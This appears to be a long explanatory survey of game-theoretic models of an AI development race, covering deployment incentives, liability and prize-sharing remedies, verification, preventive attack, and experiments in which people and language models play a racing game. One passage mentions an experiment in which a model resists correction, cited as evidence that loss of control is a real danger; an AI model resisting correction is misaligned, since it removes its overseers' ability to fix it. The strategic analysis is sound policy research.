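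Even slight self-confidence can produce this effect. With D at 500, an actor who thinks itself just two percentage points safer than its rival gains 10 from the premium, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Two rivals can both reason this way, though at least one must be wrong. Tan connects this with the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the most overconfident member of a group to act when any member can act alone.

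The same formula also implies that an actor would do better to let its rival win, even with no share of the prize, if it thought the rival's control probability was above 0.94. Few racers seem likely to have that much confidence in a rival.

The premium also depends on the leader's deployment replacing the rival's. In a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the post's author considers a case where the loser's misaligned system can still cause a catastrophe. If the rival in the example deployed later anyway, and the two failures were independent, going first would raise the chance of at least one failure to 52%, from 40% if only the rival deployed.

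In a related argument, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to "cash in" part of it for alignment work. The United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not attack before the United States won, and would then accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. It also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. In Tan's terms, an actor earns the saviour premium only if it is still safer than its rival after racing to stay ahead.

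### What changes if the rival might not deploy

Tan expects the rival to deploy because the rival does the same calculation and also prefers leading to following, so each side tries to move first. But an actor that prefers leading, at −30, to following, at −100, would still prefer zero, which it would get if neither side deployed. The model leaves out this third outcome.

To include it, let r be the rival's deployment probability, the chance that the rival deploys anyway if one holds back. With equal safety and nothing for the loser, holding back is worth:

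−r(1 − π)D

Subtracting this from the value of going first gives the first-mover incentive:

πV − I − (1 − r)(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is multiplied by 1 − r, the chance that the rival would have waited. In the running example, the incentive to go first rises from −30 if the rival is certain to wait to 70, as in Tan's model, if the rival is certain to deploy and the term vanishes. The incentive is positive once r exceeds 0.30.

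Other beliefs about the rival change this threshold:

| What the actor believes about the rival | Value of holding back | Going first pays when r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Equally safe, and a controlled victory is worth 25 to the loser | −80r | 0.38 |
| Equally safe, and a controlled victory is worth nothing to the loser | −100r | 0.30 |
| Equally safe, and a controlled victory costs the loser 50 | −140r | 0.21 |
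| Control probability of 0.6, and a controlled victory costs the loser nothing | −200r | 0.15 |

Tan describes defeat as the loss of sovereignty but gives the follower a payoff of zero when the leader keeps control, which means the follower misses the prize but loses nothing it already had. Governments that fear foreign domination would presumably see defeat as a loss, as in the case where the loser's payoff is −50, so they would race at a lower r than the basic formula implies.

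With equal safety, a large enough catastrophe can still deter an actor at any r below 1. The required size rises very quickly, however:

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | D needed to deter, when V = 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 350 |
| 0.5 | 700 |
| 0.9 | 3,500 |
| 0.99 | 35,000 |
| 1 | No amount is enough |

Someone who thinks that losing control means human extinction might set D at hundreds of times the value of the prize. Even a 1% chance that the rival will wait could then be enough to justify holding back. A government that thinks the disaster would be bad but recoverable would need to be much more confident that its rival will wait.

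### Reconciling the two groups of models

Allowing the rival to be more or less safe gives a more general form, again with no gain or loss from a controlled rival victory:

π(self)V − I − D[(1 − π(self)) − r(1 − π(rival))]

The expression in square brackets is the amount by which an actor raises the chance of catastrophe by going first. If it is positive, a larger D discourages going first. If it is zero, D makes no difference (the cancellation effect). If it is negative, going first makes a catastrophe less likely, so a larger D encourages going first (the saviour premium).

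Apparently opposed models can all be right because they describe different situations. A state that builds while its rival pauses, as in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, creates the whole risk, so a large D restrains it. If the rival is racing, the state adds only a little risk in the model of Roussel and colleagues, so D restrains it weakly. In the model of Abraham and colleagues it adds none, so D does not restrain it.

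Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's players choose once it is under way and take the opponent's acceleration as given. This describes the two models reasonably well. But even well into a race, participants can be unsure whether their rivals would deploy a system they could not control, so heavy spending on AI research does not push r to 1.

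Restraint is much more fragile when the rival is less careful. If the actor has a 0.8 probability of keeping control and the rival 0.6, the expression in square brackets falls to zero when r, the probability that the rival deploys, is 0.5. Above that point, no catastrophe is large enough to deter the actor, because each increase in D adds more to the danger of waiting than to the danger of going first. If the rival were equally careful, a large enough catastrophe could still deter the actor when r is 0.9.

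### How high r is likely to be

An actor can hold back temporarily. In the running example, going first breaks even after 18% more research time, which would be about six and a half months for a project that has already done three years of safety work. If the rival had a 5% chance of deploying each month, its chance of deploying during that period (r) would be about 0.28, just low enough to make waiting worthwhile.

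The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will deploy. If seven independent rivals each had a 5% chance of deploying, there would be a 30% chance that at least one did. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the programmes had little prospect of building a superintelligence. Still, an agreement between two governments lowers r only to the extent that it binds everyone else who could deploy. Tan finds that the cancellation effect also holds with more than two players, since each would suffer the same catastrophe whoever caused it.

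Hostility and capability also affect r. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is capable, the leader has good reason to expect the laggard to deploy recklessly, and therefore to consider doing the same.

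Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and their doubts imply a low r. They point to the absence of the secrecy and strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Beliefs about r can also be self-fulfilling. In the running example, a side that believes r is above 0.30 will race, which gives its rival good reason to believe the same. If both sides start with a lower estimate, both could wait, even with the same prize and the same fear of catastrophe.

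### Whether a smaller disaster would change minds

Tan is sceptical that a limited AI disaster would act as a "warning shot" and persuade states to cooperate, as some researchers hope. It may convince leaders that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels out, and leaders who consider themselves safer than their rivals may race even harder. On this view, a disaster would help only if it led governments to change the rules of the race.

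This follows if the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival might not deploy, a warning can have a considerable effect. If it persuaded both sides that D was 1,000 instead of 500, the value of r above which going first is the better choice would rise from 0.30 to 0.65. If it instead lowered their estimates of π from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold would rise to 0.84. A disaster blamed on one careless company would probably have less effect, since other developers could decide that the lesson did not apply to them.

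*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives another reason why greater danger may produce less caution. People can partly or fully offset their own mortality by having children, but they can't offset human extinction this way. The risk of extinction therefore makes people discount the future more, which reduces their incentive to invest in preventing extinction.

At a 1% annual risk of extinction, a benefit due in 20 years loses about 18% of its expected value, and at 5% it loses about 64%. Safety research becomes less attractive if its benefits come late while the profits from deployment come early. Tan regards the two mechanisms as complementary, because the cancellation effect does not depend on how patient anyone is, and impatience could weaken restraint even when the rival is certain to wait. Impatience matters less if superintelligence is close, because a 5% annual risk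 removes only about 10% of a benefit's value over two years.

### Making deployment cost more

Since a larger shared catastrophe does not deter in this model, Tan proposes that a regulator impose a liability on whoever deploys an unsafe system. Only the leader would pay it, so it would not cancel out. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D, or 1,000 in the running example, would make a racer wait for the same prize as the social planner. By the paper's definition, a liability of D would be enough to close the suicide region, because it would raise the preemption threshold to 137.5.

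Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so liability would not further deter a leader who expects to die if control fails. Tan therefore proposes that the developer place capital in escrow or in a catastrophe bond in advance, and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows.

This design is stronger than the paper's formula suggests. The formula multiplies the liability by 1 − π, as if the leader lost the money only when its system failed. If the leader loses the deposit for any uncertified deployment, a deposit of 200 has the same effect as a liability of 1,000 in the formula. In the running example, a certain loss of 70 would make following as attractive as leading, even if the rival were sure to deploy.

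The deposit would still have to be very large if the prize were worth trillions of dollars. Tan concedes that 2D is impossible for an existential catastrophe and that a leader might willingly forfeit even a huge deposit for total dominance. The scheme is also much easier to impose on a company than on a superpower, because no court or custodian could keep a deposit from a state that had just gained the power to overrule everyone.

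### Making victory worth less

Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, an advance commitment to distribute the profits from very advanced AI. A larger share for the follower reduces what the leader gains and makes second place more bearable. The suicide region disappears when the share reaches:

S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

With the standard numbers, the required share is 100/210, or about 48%. At that share, the preemption and survival thresholds are both 262.5, which is also the planner's threshold. The required share rises with D but never exceeds a half. If the split were exactly equal, neither side would have any reason to accept the loss that comes with going first. Tan accepts the risk of too much delay because people can recover from late benefits but not from extinction.

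If the rival is not certain to deploy, a state can make restraint more likely without promising the loser nearly half of its winnings. For example, if the loser received 20% of the prize, the value of r above which going first is the better choice would rise from 0.30 to 0.55.

The promise is hard to make believable. A country can share revenue or medicines with a rival, but not military supremacy over that rival. If victory gave the winner power over everyone else, the winner could also break the agreement. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, but those commitments would have to be in place before either side won.

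Tan also considers verification through independent safety audits and monitoring of computing hardware. If a leader can confirm that its rival is far from being able to deploy, it can ignore the preemption threshold and wait until deployment is worth the risk. Monitoring works by lowering r, without changing any payoffs, which suggests that Tan is too quick to dismiss voluntary pauses because they don't change the payoffs.

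Good monitoring can also cause panic near the end of the race. A laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system because it expects to lose everything otherwise. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that a side that knows it is losing still has something to gain by waiting.

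## What shared awareness of the risk can and cannot do in theory

Monitoring can show a leader how close a rival is to deploying a dangerous system. But the rival's decision to deploy it also depends on how dangerous it thinks the system is and what it thinks the other side believes. A government that takes the risk of losing control seriously may still race because it doubts that its rival takes the risk seriously.

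### Knowing that the other side knows

Suppose that both sides in a trust dilemma have these payoffs, with a side's own payoff in each cell:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 60 | −20 |
| **Race** | 50 | 10 |

If p is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 60p − 20(1 − p) and racing is worth 50p + 10(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.75, so restraint is at least as good as racing only if a side is at least 75% sure that its rival will restrain. In other words, r, the rival's deployment probability, must be no higher than 25%. A side that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats it as 50% likely to restrain, expects 20 from restraint and 30 from racing, so it races.

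These payoffs already include the danger. A leader who ignored it might value racing alone at 80 instead of 50, and would then race no matter what the rival did.

Private belief in the danger changes what a side wants but does not lower r. If only A is worried, B will race. If A realises this, it will race too, because its payoff is then 10 if it races and −20 if it holds back.

Shared belief may not be enough either. Suppose both sides are worried, but A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is not. An unworried B would certainly race, so A puts r at 30% or more and races. Even if A were certain that B is worried, it might still race if it thought B had the same 30% doubt about A, because it would expect that doubt to make B race.

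Common knowledge of the danger means that each side knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on. This removes these doubts and makes mutual restraint possible. But a mutual race also remains stable, because each side can know that the other is frightened and still expect it to race. To avoid a race, they need a shared understanding of both the danger and what each will do. Formal talks, such as the 2026 dialogue between the United States and China, could help with both.

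Shared understanding of the danger does not have to be perfect to favor restraint. If both sides accept a 10% chance that the other ignores the danger, and a side that worries about it plans to hold back, restraint is worth 52 and racing 46. If the chance is 30%, racing is slightly better, by 38 to 36.

Katzke and Futerman argue that as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, a state needs less confidence that its rival will show restraint. But awareness of the danger lowers the required confidence only if each side also fears its own system. If a worse catastrophe lowers the payoff by 20 in every outcome where anyone races, the required confidence falls from 75% to 50%. If each side thinks only its rival's system is dangerous, the payoff falls by 20 only in the two outcomes where the rival races. The gap still widens from 50 to 70, but the required confidence stays at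 75%.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Learning about a rival's progress is different from learning about the danger, and it can make a state more or less cautious. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams were safest when they knew no team's capability, including their own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends that model by letting luck affect who wins.

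Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Precautions, enmity and payoffs work as they do in the older model. A state's performance is again its capability minus its safety level, with capability drawn at random between 0 and μ.

The addition is decisiveness, m, which measures how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

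A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness (m) is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. Decisiveness is probably low early in a field's history, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows either side's capability, each state knows only its own, and both states know both. Only capability is ever uncertain in the model. Both states always know how decisive the race is and how precautions affect the chance of disaster, so the model does not cover what happens when states disagree about the danger.

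Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. The paper's main example sets μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, the formulas give no risk of disaster when m is 4, about 5% when m is 6 and 20% when the better performer always wins. Knowing neither capability is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own, since a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind does not know whether taking risks would help it.

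Disclosing both competitors' capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the gap between them. If the gap is large, the laggard has little reason to gamble and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. If it is small, both cut their precautions to get ahead. In the main example, disclosure makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

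This is because evenly matched states that can see each other's capability restore their precautions quickly as decisiveness falls, since cutting corners then gains them much less. States that see only their own capability adjust more slowly, and the weak ones keep taking risks. However, disclosure may do little harm when decisiveness is high. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the risk in the example is just under 50% with or without disclosure.

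Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. If Soviet leaders had credibly disclosed their real numbers, they might have prevented the build-up. By contrast, nobody could doubt the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, and it spurred on an American programme that was only four months behind.

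Two extensions of the model are relevant to AI. In the first, the loser can also run dangerous tests, as AI developers may do long before anyone wins. Each state then benefits less from its own caution. If both states' precautions matter equally, the 20% risk in the example rises to 56%.

The second allows states to differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. The race becomes safer as states, on average, think a disaster would be worse. But a state that fears disaster takes fewer precautions when its rival is reckless than when its rival is careful, so warning only one side achieves less than warning both.

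States in this model cannot react to each other or make agreements, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. Openness therefore looks most useful early in a race, or when rivals can still react, and most dangerous near the end of a close race.

### Why disagreement defeats restraint

Even people who all want to avoid a catastrophe will differ about how likely it is. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's net benefit, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The action is therefore taken whenever the most optimistic member's estimate is positive, even if everyone else's is negative.

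If N members each have an independent chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each of five AI developers independently has a 20% chance of badly underestimating the risk. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and it occurs even if every developer is unbiased and cares only about the common good.

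The error also affects developers who judge the risk correctly. Each of them faces four others, and there is a 59% chance that at least one of the four has misjudged the risk. Under the payoffs above, a developer should race if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that someone else will. Each of the other four would need to have less than a 7% chance of misjudging the risk to bring the combined chance below 25%.

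These figures apply only if the developers' errors are independent. Developers who read the same research and employ similar people may well make the same errors. If their errors always coincided, the chance of a mistake would be only 20%, but all five would make it at once.

Common knowledge could in principle remove the disagreement. Bostrom and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people must agree if they start from the same assumptions and have common knowledge of one another's estimates. But people rarely start from the same assumptions, and it is hard to make honest estimates common knowledge.

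Another remedy is for an optimist to ask why nobody else has acted. In one of the paper's examples, true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and a member of a group of four should act only if it estimates the benefit to be above 1. The group could also vote. Both remedies are designed for people who want what is best for everyone. A company that hopes to win the prize, or sees a saviour premium in beating less careful rivals, has less reason to doubt its own estimate or accept the result of a vote.

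### Why a rival may not believe a warning

A worried side can try to persuade its rival that the danger is real, but the rival may suspect a trick to slow it down. With the payoffs above, each side does better when the other holds back, whether it also holds back (60 instead of −20) or races (50 instead of 10). A side that intends to race would therefore want to give the same warning.

A sceptic who starts at even odds that a rival is showing restraint can reach 75% confidence only with evidence that is three times as likely to come from a restrained rival as from a racing one. A warning that both would be equally likely to give does not change the odds. Passing an inspection is just enough to reach 75% if the inspection would expose two out of three secret projects and never raises a false alarm.

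The rival does not have to trust the sender if it can check the evidence of danger itself, for example by repeating an experiment in which a model resists correction. This may persuade the rival that the danger is real, but it does not show what the sender will do. Honest governments can also misread each other. The essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

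Sacrifices are more convincing than words, but only if a side that plans to race would lose more by making them than a side that plans to hold back. Suppose a deceitful rival values racing alone at 80. If it talks the other side out of racing, its payoff rises from 10 to 80, a gain of 70. An honest side's payoff would rise only from 10 to 60, a gain of 50. The deceiver would therefore give up more to be trusted, so a sacrifice that is equally large for both doesn't prove that a side is honest. Sealing AI chips or admitting inspectors to data centres works better, because a side planning a secret project would lose much more by doing so.

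Rendall and colleagues suggest that states share safety research to show that they intend to cooperate. They compare this to the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But even a state that is racing doesn't want its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so sharing is better evidence that a state fears an accident than that it will hold back. Sharing could also make the rival confident enough to deploy its system.

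Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because verification requires inspectors to see enough to confirm that a state is complying without learning enough to threaten its security. Katzke and Futerman think this would be easier with superintelligence, since it would require enormous data centres that a state could keep separate from its military AI. They concede that arms control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

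### Fear of a rival's accident as a reason to attack

If a rival's system could kill everyone, a state has a reason to stop the project by force even if it has no interest in the prize. In the running example, waiting carries an expected loss of 100 if the rival is certain to deploy. An attack that was sure to stop the project would therefore be worthwhile if its own expected loss, including from retaliation, was below 100. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, that threshold would rise to 200. Tan's cancellation effect does not apply here, because a successful attack prevents the catastrophe.

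*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on the claim that one state's superintelligence threatens every other state's survival, whether that state loses control of it or keeps control and can dominate the others. Other states would therefore try to disable the project, first through spying and covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks and, if necessary, strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to race. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

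In their account, a single rival that considers the risk unacceptable is enough to cause sabotage. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since the most worried actor determines whether anyone attacks the system, just as the least worried determines whether anyone builds it.

Making leaders more aware of AI's power could therefore make war more likely. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would tempt states to go to war over the technology. The newsletter Import AI concludes from their research that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, which leaves experts unsure how much to tell policymakers. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war but more likely to underestimate the danger of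 losing control.

An attack may not be practical. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would be unreliable, and governments would have no obvious threshold for when to strike. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each project would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the project.

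These doubts greatly reduce the value of attacking. If an attack has a 50% chance of success and the rival has a 30% chance of deploying, the benefit falls from 100 to 15. Few leaders would risk war with a nuclear power for a benefit that small. But a leader who thinks the catastrophe would be a hundred times worse would still put the benefit at 1,500.

### Why the same threat can lead to a bargain

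Each side's ability to harm the other also gives both a reason to negotiate. Suppose the worried state would lose 60 by launching an attack that is sure to work. If the risk of losing control is 20% and the state's expected loss from it is 100, the state would attack. But if the developer reduced the risk to just under 12%, the expected loss would fall below 60 and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

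This would take about 32% more research time on Tan's learning curve. It would also raise the developer's own value of going first from −30 to about 18. Both sides would be better off with the delay than with an attack if the developer could prove that its system was safer and if the rival did not use the time to overtake it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how the threat of sabotage could produce such a deal. A state that can sabotage a project can use that threat to demand inspections, and the developer has reason to accept them to protect its investment. Each side's readiness to act must be common knowledge, so that neither side doubts the threat or mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a wider war.

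An agreement can also include rewards. In *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but if the rewards of being first are high, it works only for certain gaps between leader and laggard.

Fear of domination makes a bargain much harder. Suppose that even a controlled victory by the developer would cost the worried state 50. The developer would then have to raise its chance of keeping control to about 98%, instead of 88%, to make an attack costing 60 not worthwhile. If such a victory cost the worried state more than 60, no amount of safety would be enough, and the two sides would also have to agree on limits to the winner's power.

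## Experiments and war games on racing under risk

The models assume that each side works out its payoffs and acts on them. Researchers have studied how people behave by paying volunteers to race each other for small prizes and by asking officials to act out an AI crisis. The volunteers responded much more to their rivals' behaviour than to the size of the risk.

### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and had each run a company in a race for technological supremacy. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on how the games went.

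In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

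For players who make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, which is the expected length, the rules give these average payoffs in points:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

When the risk is 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the players face a trust dilemma, in which holding back is better only if the rival is likely enough to hold back too. A player needs to be at least 68% confident of that when the risk is 60%, but only 3% confident when it is 90%. Anyone reasoning this way should therefore be far more cautious at 90% than at 60%.

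The volunteers played Unsafe only slightly less often when the risk was much higher. From the second round on, they chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. A winner who played Unsafe that often had a 6% chance of losing everything at the lowest risk level, about 33% at the middle level and 51% at the highest.

The risk may not have caused even that small fall. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare only the 60% and 90% groups, and they added the 10% group months later. South Africans made up 69% of this later group but only 23% of the 60% group. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in a regression that controls for players' backgrounds and the influence partners have on each other. Players' general attitude to risk, as measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict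 their behaviour in the race.

The 90% risk may have deterred players so little partly because a single Unsafe move in a nine-round race adds only a 10% chance of a setback. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who makes that one move also wins the whole prize instead of half, which raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. The rules therefore reward a player for being slightly less careful than the rival, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

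The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both sides played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. But this result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the researchers leave the player's opening move out of the analysis. The game's rules also give players who are behind a reason to gamble. Only winners can suffer a setback, so Unsafe moves carry no penalty for these players unless they catch up.

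Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Some people may have played Unsafe because they found it exciting to gamble with a £2 prize.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models into the same game at the same three levels of risk. Most were small, cheap models, and they played against copies of themselves. These are the shares of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds, averaged across the risk levels:

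| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

Each model played much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while nearly all of the games by the two Claude models followed two patterns, both of which began with Safe moves on each side. Playing against a copy of itself probably helps a cautious model stay cautious, since it never meets a reckless rival.

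The best predictor of Unsafe play also varied by model. It was the level of risk for two of the Gemini models, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the rival's last move for Claude Sonnet 5, as it was for people.

Neither people nor models behaved as theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of the game in which successful strategies spread through a population. With its main settings, Unsafe play stays near 99% at the two lower risk levels and falls to 2% at the highest. The model's results resemble the volunteers' behaviour only after the researchers add a lot of random choice.

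In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe about 25% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano about 84%. Both rates are higher than in the opening rounds of the two-player game, but Pham and colleagues found no steady rise as they added players. Instructions made a bigger difference. In rounds in which it was leading, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 6% of the time when the prompt described the company's executive as very cautious and 63% when it described a keen risk-taker.

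It is unclear how well language models understand the game. In a separate check, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game changed the model's choices if P meant Safe, but not if Q did. A model that avoids Unsafe moves may therefore be reacting to the word rather than the danger.

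### When everyone shares the loss

In the race game, the setback hits only the winner, and the loser keeps the points they have earned. The game therefore includes the forfeited prize but leaves out the catastrophe cost, D, which made up most of the risk discount in the opening example. If the setback wiped out both players' points, a player who always chose Safe against an Unsafe rival would do even worse, expecting about 2 points instead of 5 at a maximum risk of 60%.

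Economists have studied shared losses in games modelled on climate negotiations. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. They did not mention the climate to the students, so the results could apply to any danger that begins at a threshold.

Each student started with €31, including 20 chips that they could give to a joint project. Ten chips were worth 10 cents each and ten were worth €1 each. Every chip given paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before deciding, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

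Each student ends up with €32.50 if all ten give 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody gives anything. A student who gives nothing while the other nine give 15 makes the group miss the threshold and ends up with €22.75. A student therefore earns more by contributing if everyone else does, as in a trust dilemma.

Barrett and Dannenberg then made the threshold uncertain. In these groups, a computerised spinning wheel chose it after the students had contributed, with every value between 100 and 200 chips equally likely. Each chip above 100 lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each member on top of the usual 5 cents. A student who gave a €1 chip got only 20 cents back, although the group as a whole gained €2. The trust dilemma had become a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would do well if all gave everything, ending up with €30 each, but each student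 did better by keeping their own €1 chips.

The results were remarkably clear:

| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average total pledged | Average total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

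Students who did not know the threshold promised slightly more than those who did, but gave about half as much. About four in five of them gave less than they had pledged, while 98% of the students who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged. Communication helped only the students who already had a reason to keep their word.

Cooperation was fragile even when the threshold was known. The two failures each happened because one student gave much less than promised. If 2% of people do this, a group of ten has an 18% chance of including at least one person who does.

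Not knowing the size of the loss did no harm. The parties to an AI agreement may therefore not need to agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, as long as they all think it would be bad enough. The threshold is a harder problem, because nobody knows which AI system will be the first that people cannot control.

Suppose each developer would lose 500 if control were lost, and the first uncontrollable system is equally likely to be any of the next 100 improvements. The next improvement then carries a 1% risk, so its developer's expected loss is 5. The developer will go ahead if it gains more than 5, even if its rivals are holding back. If ten parties would each lose 500 in the same catastrophe, their combined expected loss is 50. If everyone knew which improvement was the dangerous one, the developer would lose 500 by making it, five times the prize in the running example.

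Developers and governments might not need to know exactly where the threshold lies. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that groups can cooperate when the threshold is only slightly uncertain, and that behaviour changes sharply once the uncertainty passes a certain level. With the payoffs in their 2012 game, a student gains by giving the last expensive chip only if the threshold's possible range is less than about 16 chips wide, and the range in that experiment was 100. A vague warning is still better than none, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

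This suggests that research narrowing down when AI systems become dangerous could encourage restraint more than further evidence that the catastrophe would be terrible. Where the threshold stays uncertain, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the payoffs. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If a country loses more by being left out than it gains by free-riding, it will want to join as long as the others do.

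The students had less reason to defect than AI developers have. They could save a few euros by holding back their chips, but nobody won a prize for being first or gained power over the rest. But they chose only once and got no warning as they approached the threshold, whereas developers can watch each new system for signs of trouble. In the earlier climate games that Barrett and Dannenberg discuss, almost none of the groups could communicate, and success with a known threshold seemed to depend largely on chance.

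### Officials in an imagined crisis

War games have more suitable players and richer situations than laboratory experiments, but their results are harder to interpret. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race, players act as the American and Chinese governments and as companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators drew lessons from their experience of 43 games over four years. Players often negotiated international agreements, which then often came under strain. The facilitators didn't compare groups that faced a high and a low risk of losing control, so their account can't show whether fear of losing control led players to negotiate.

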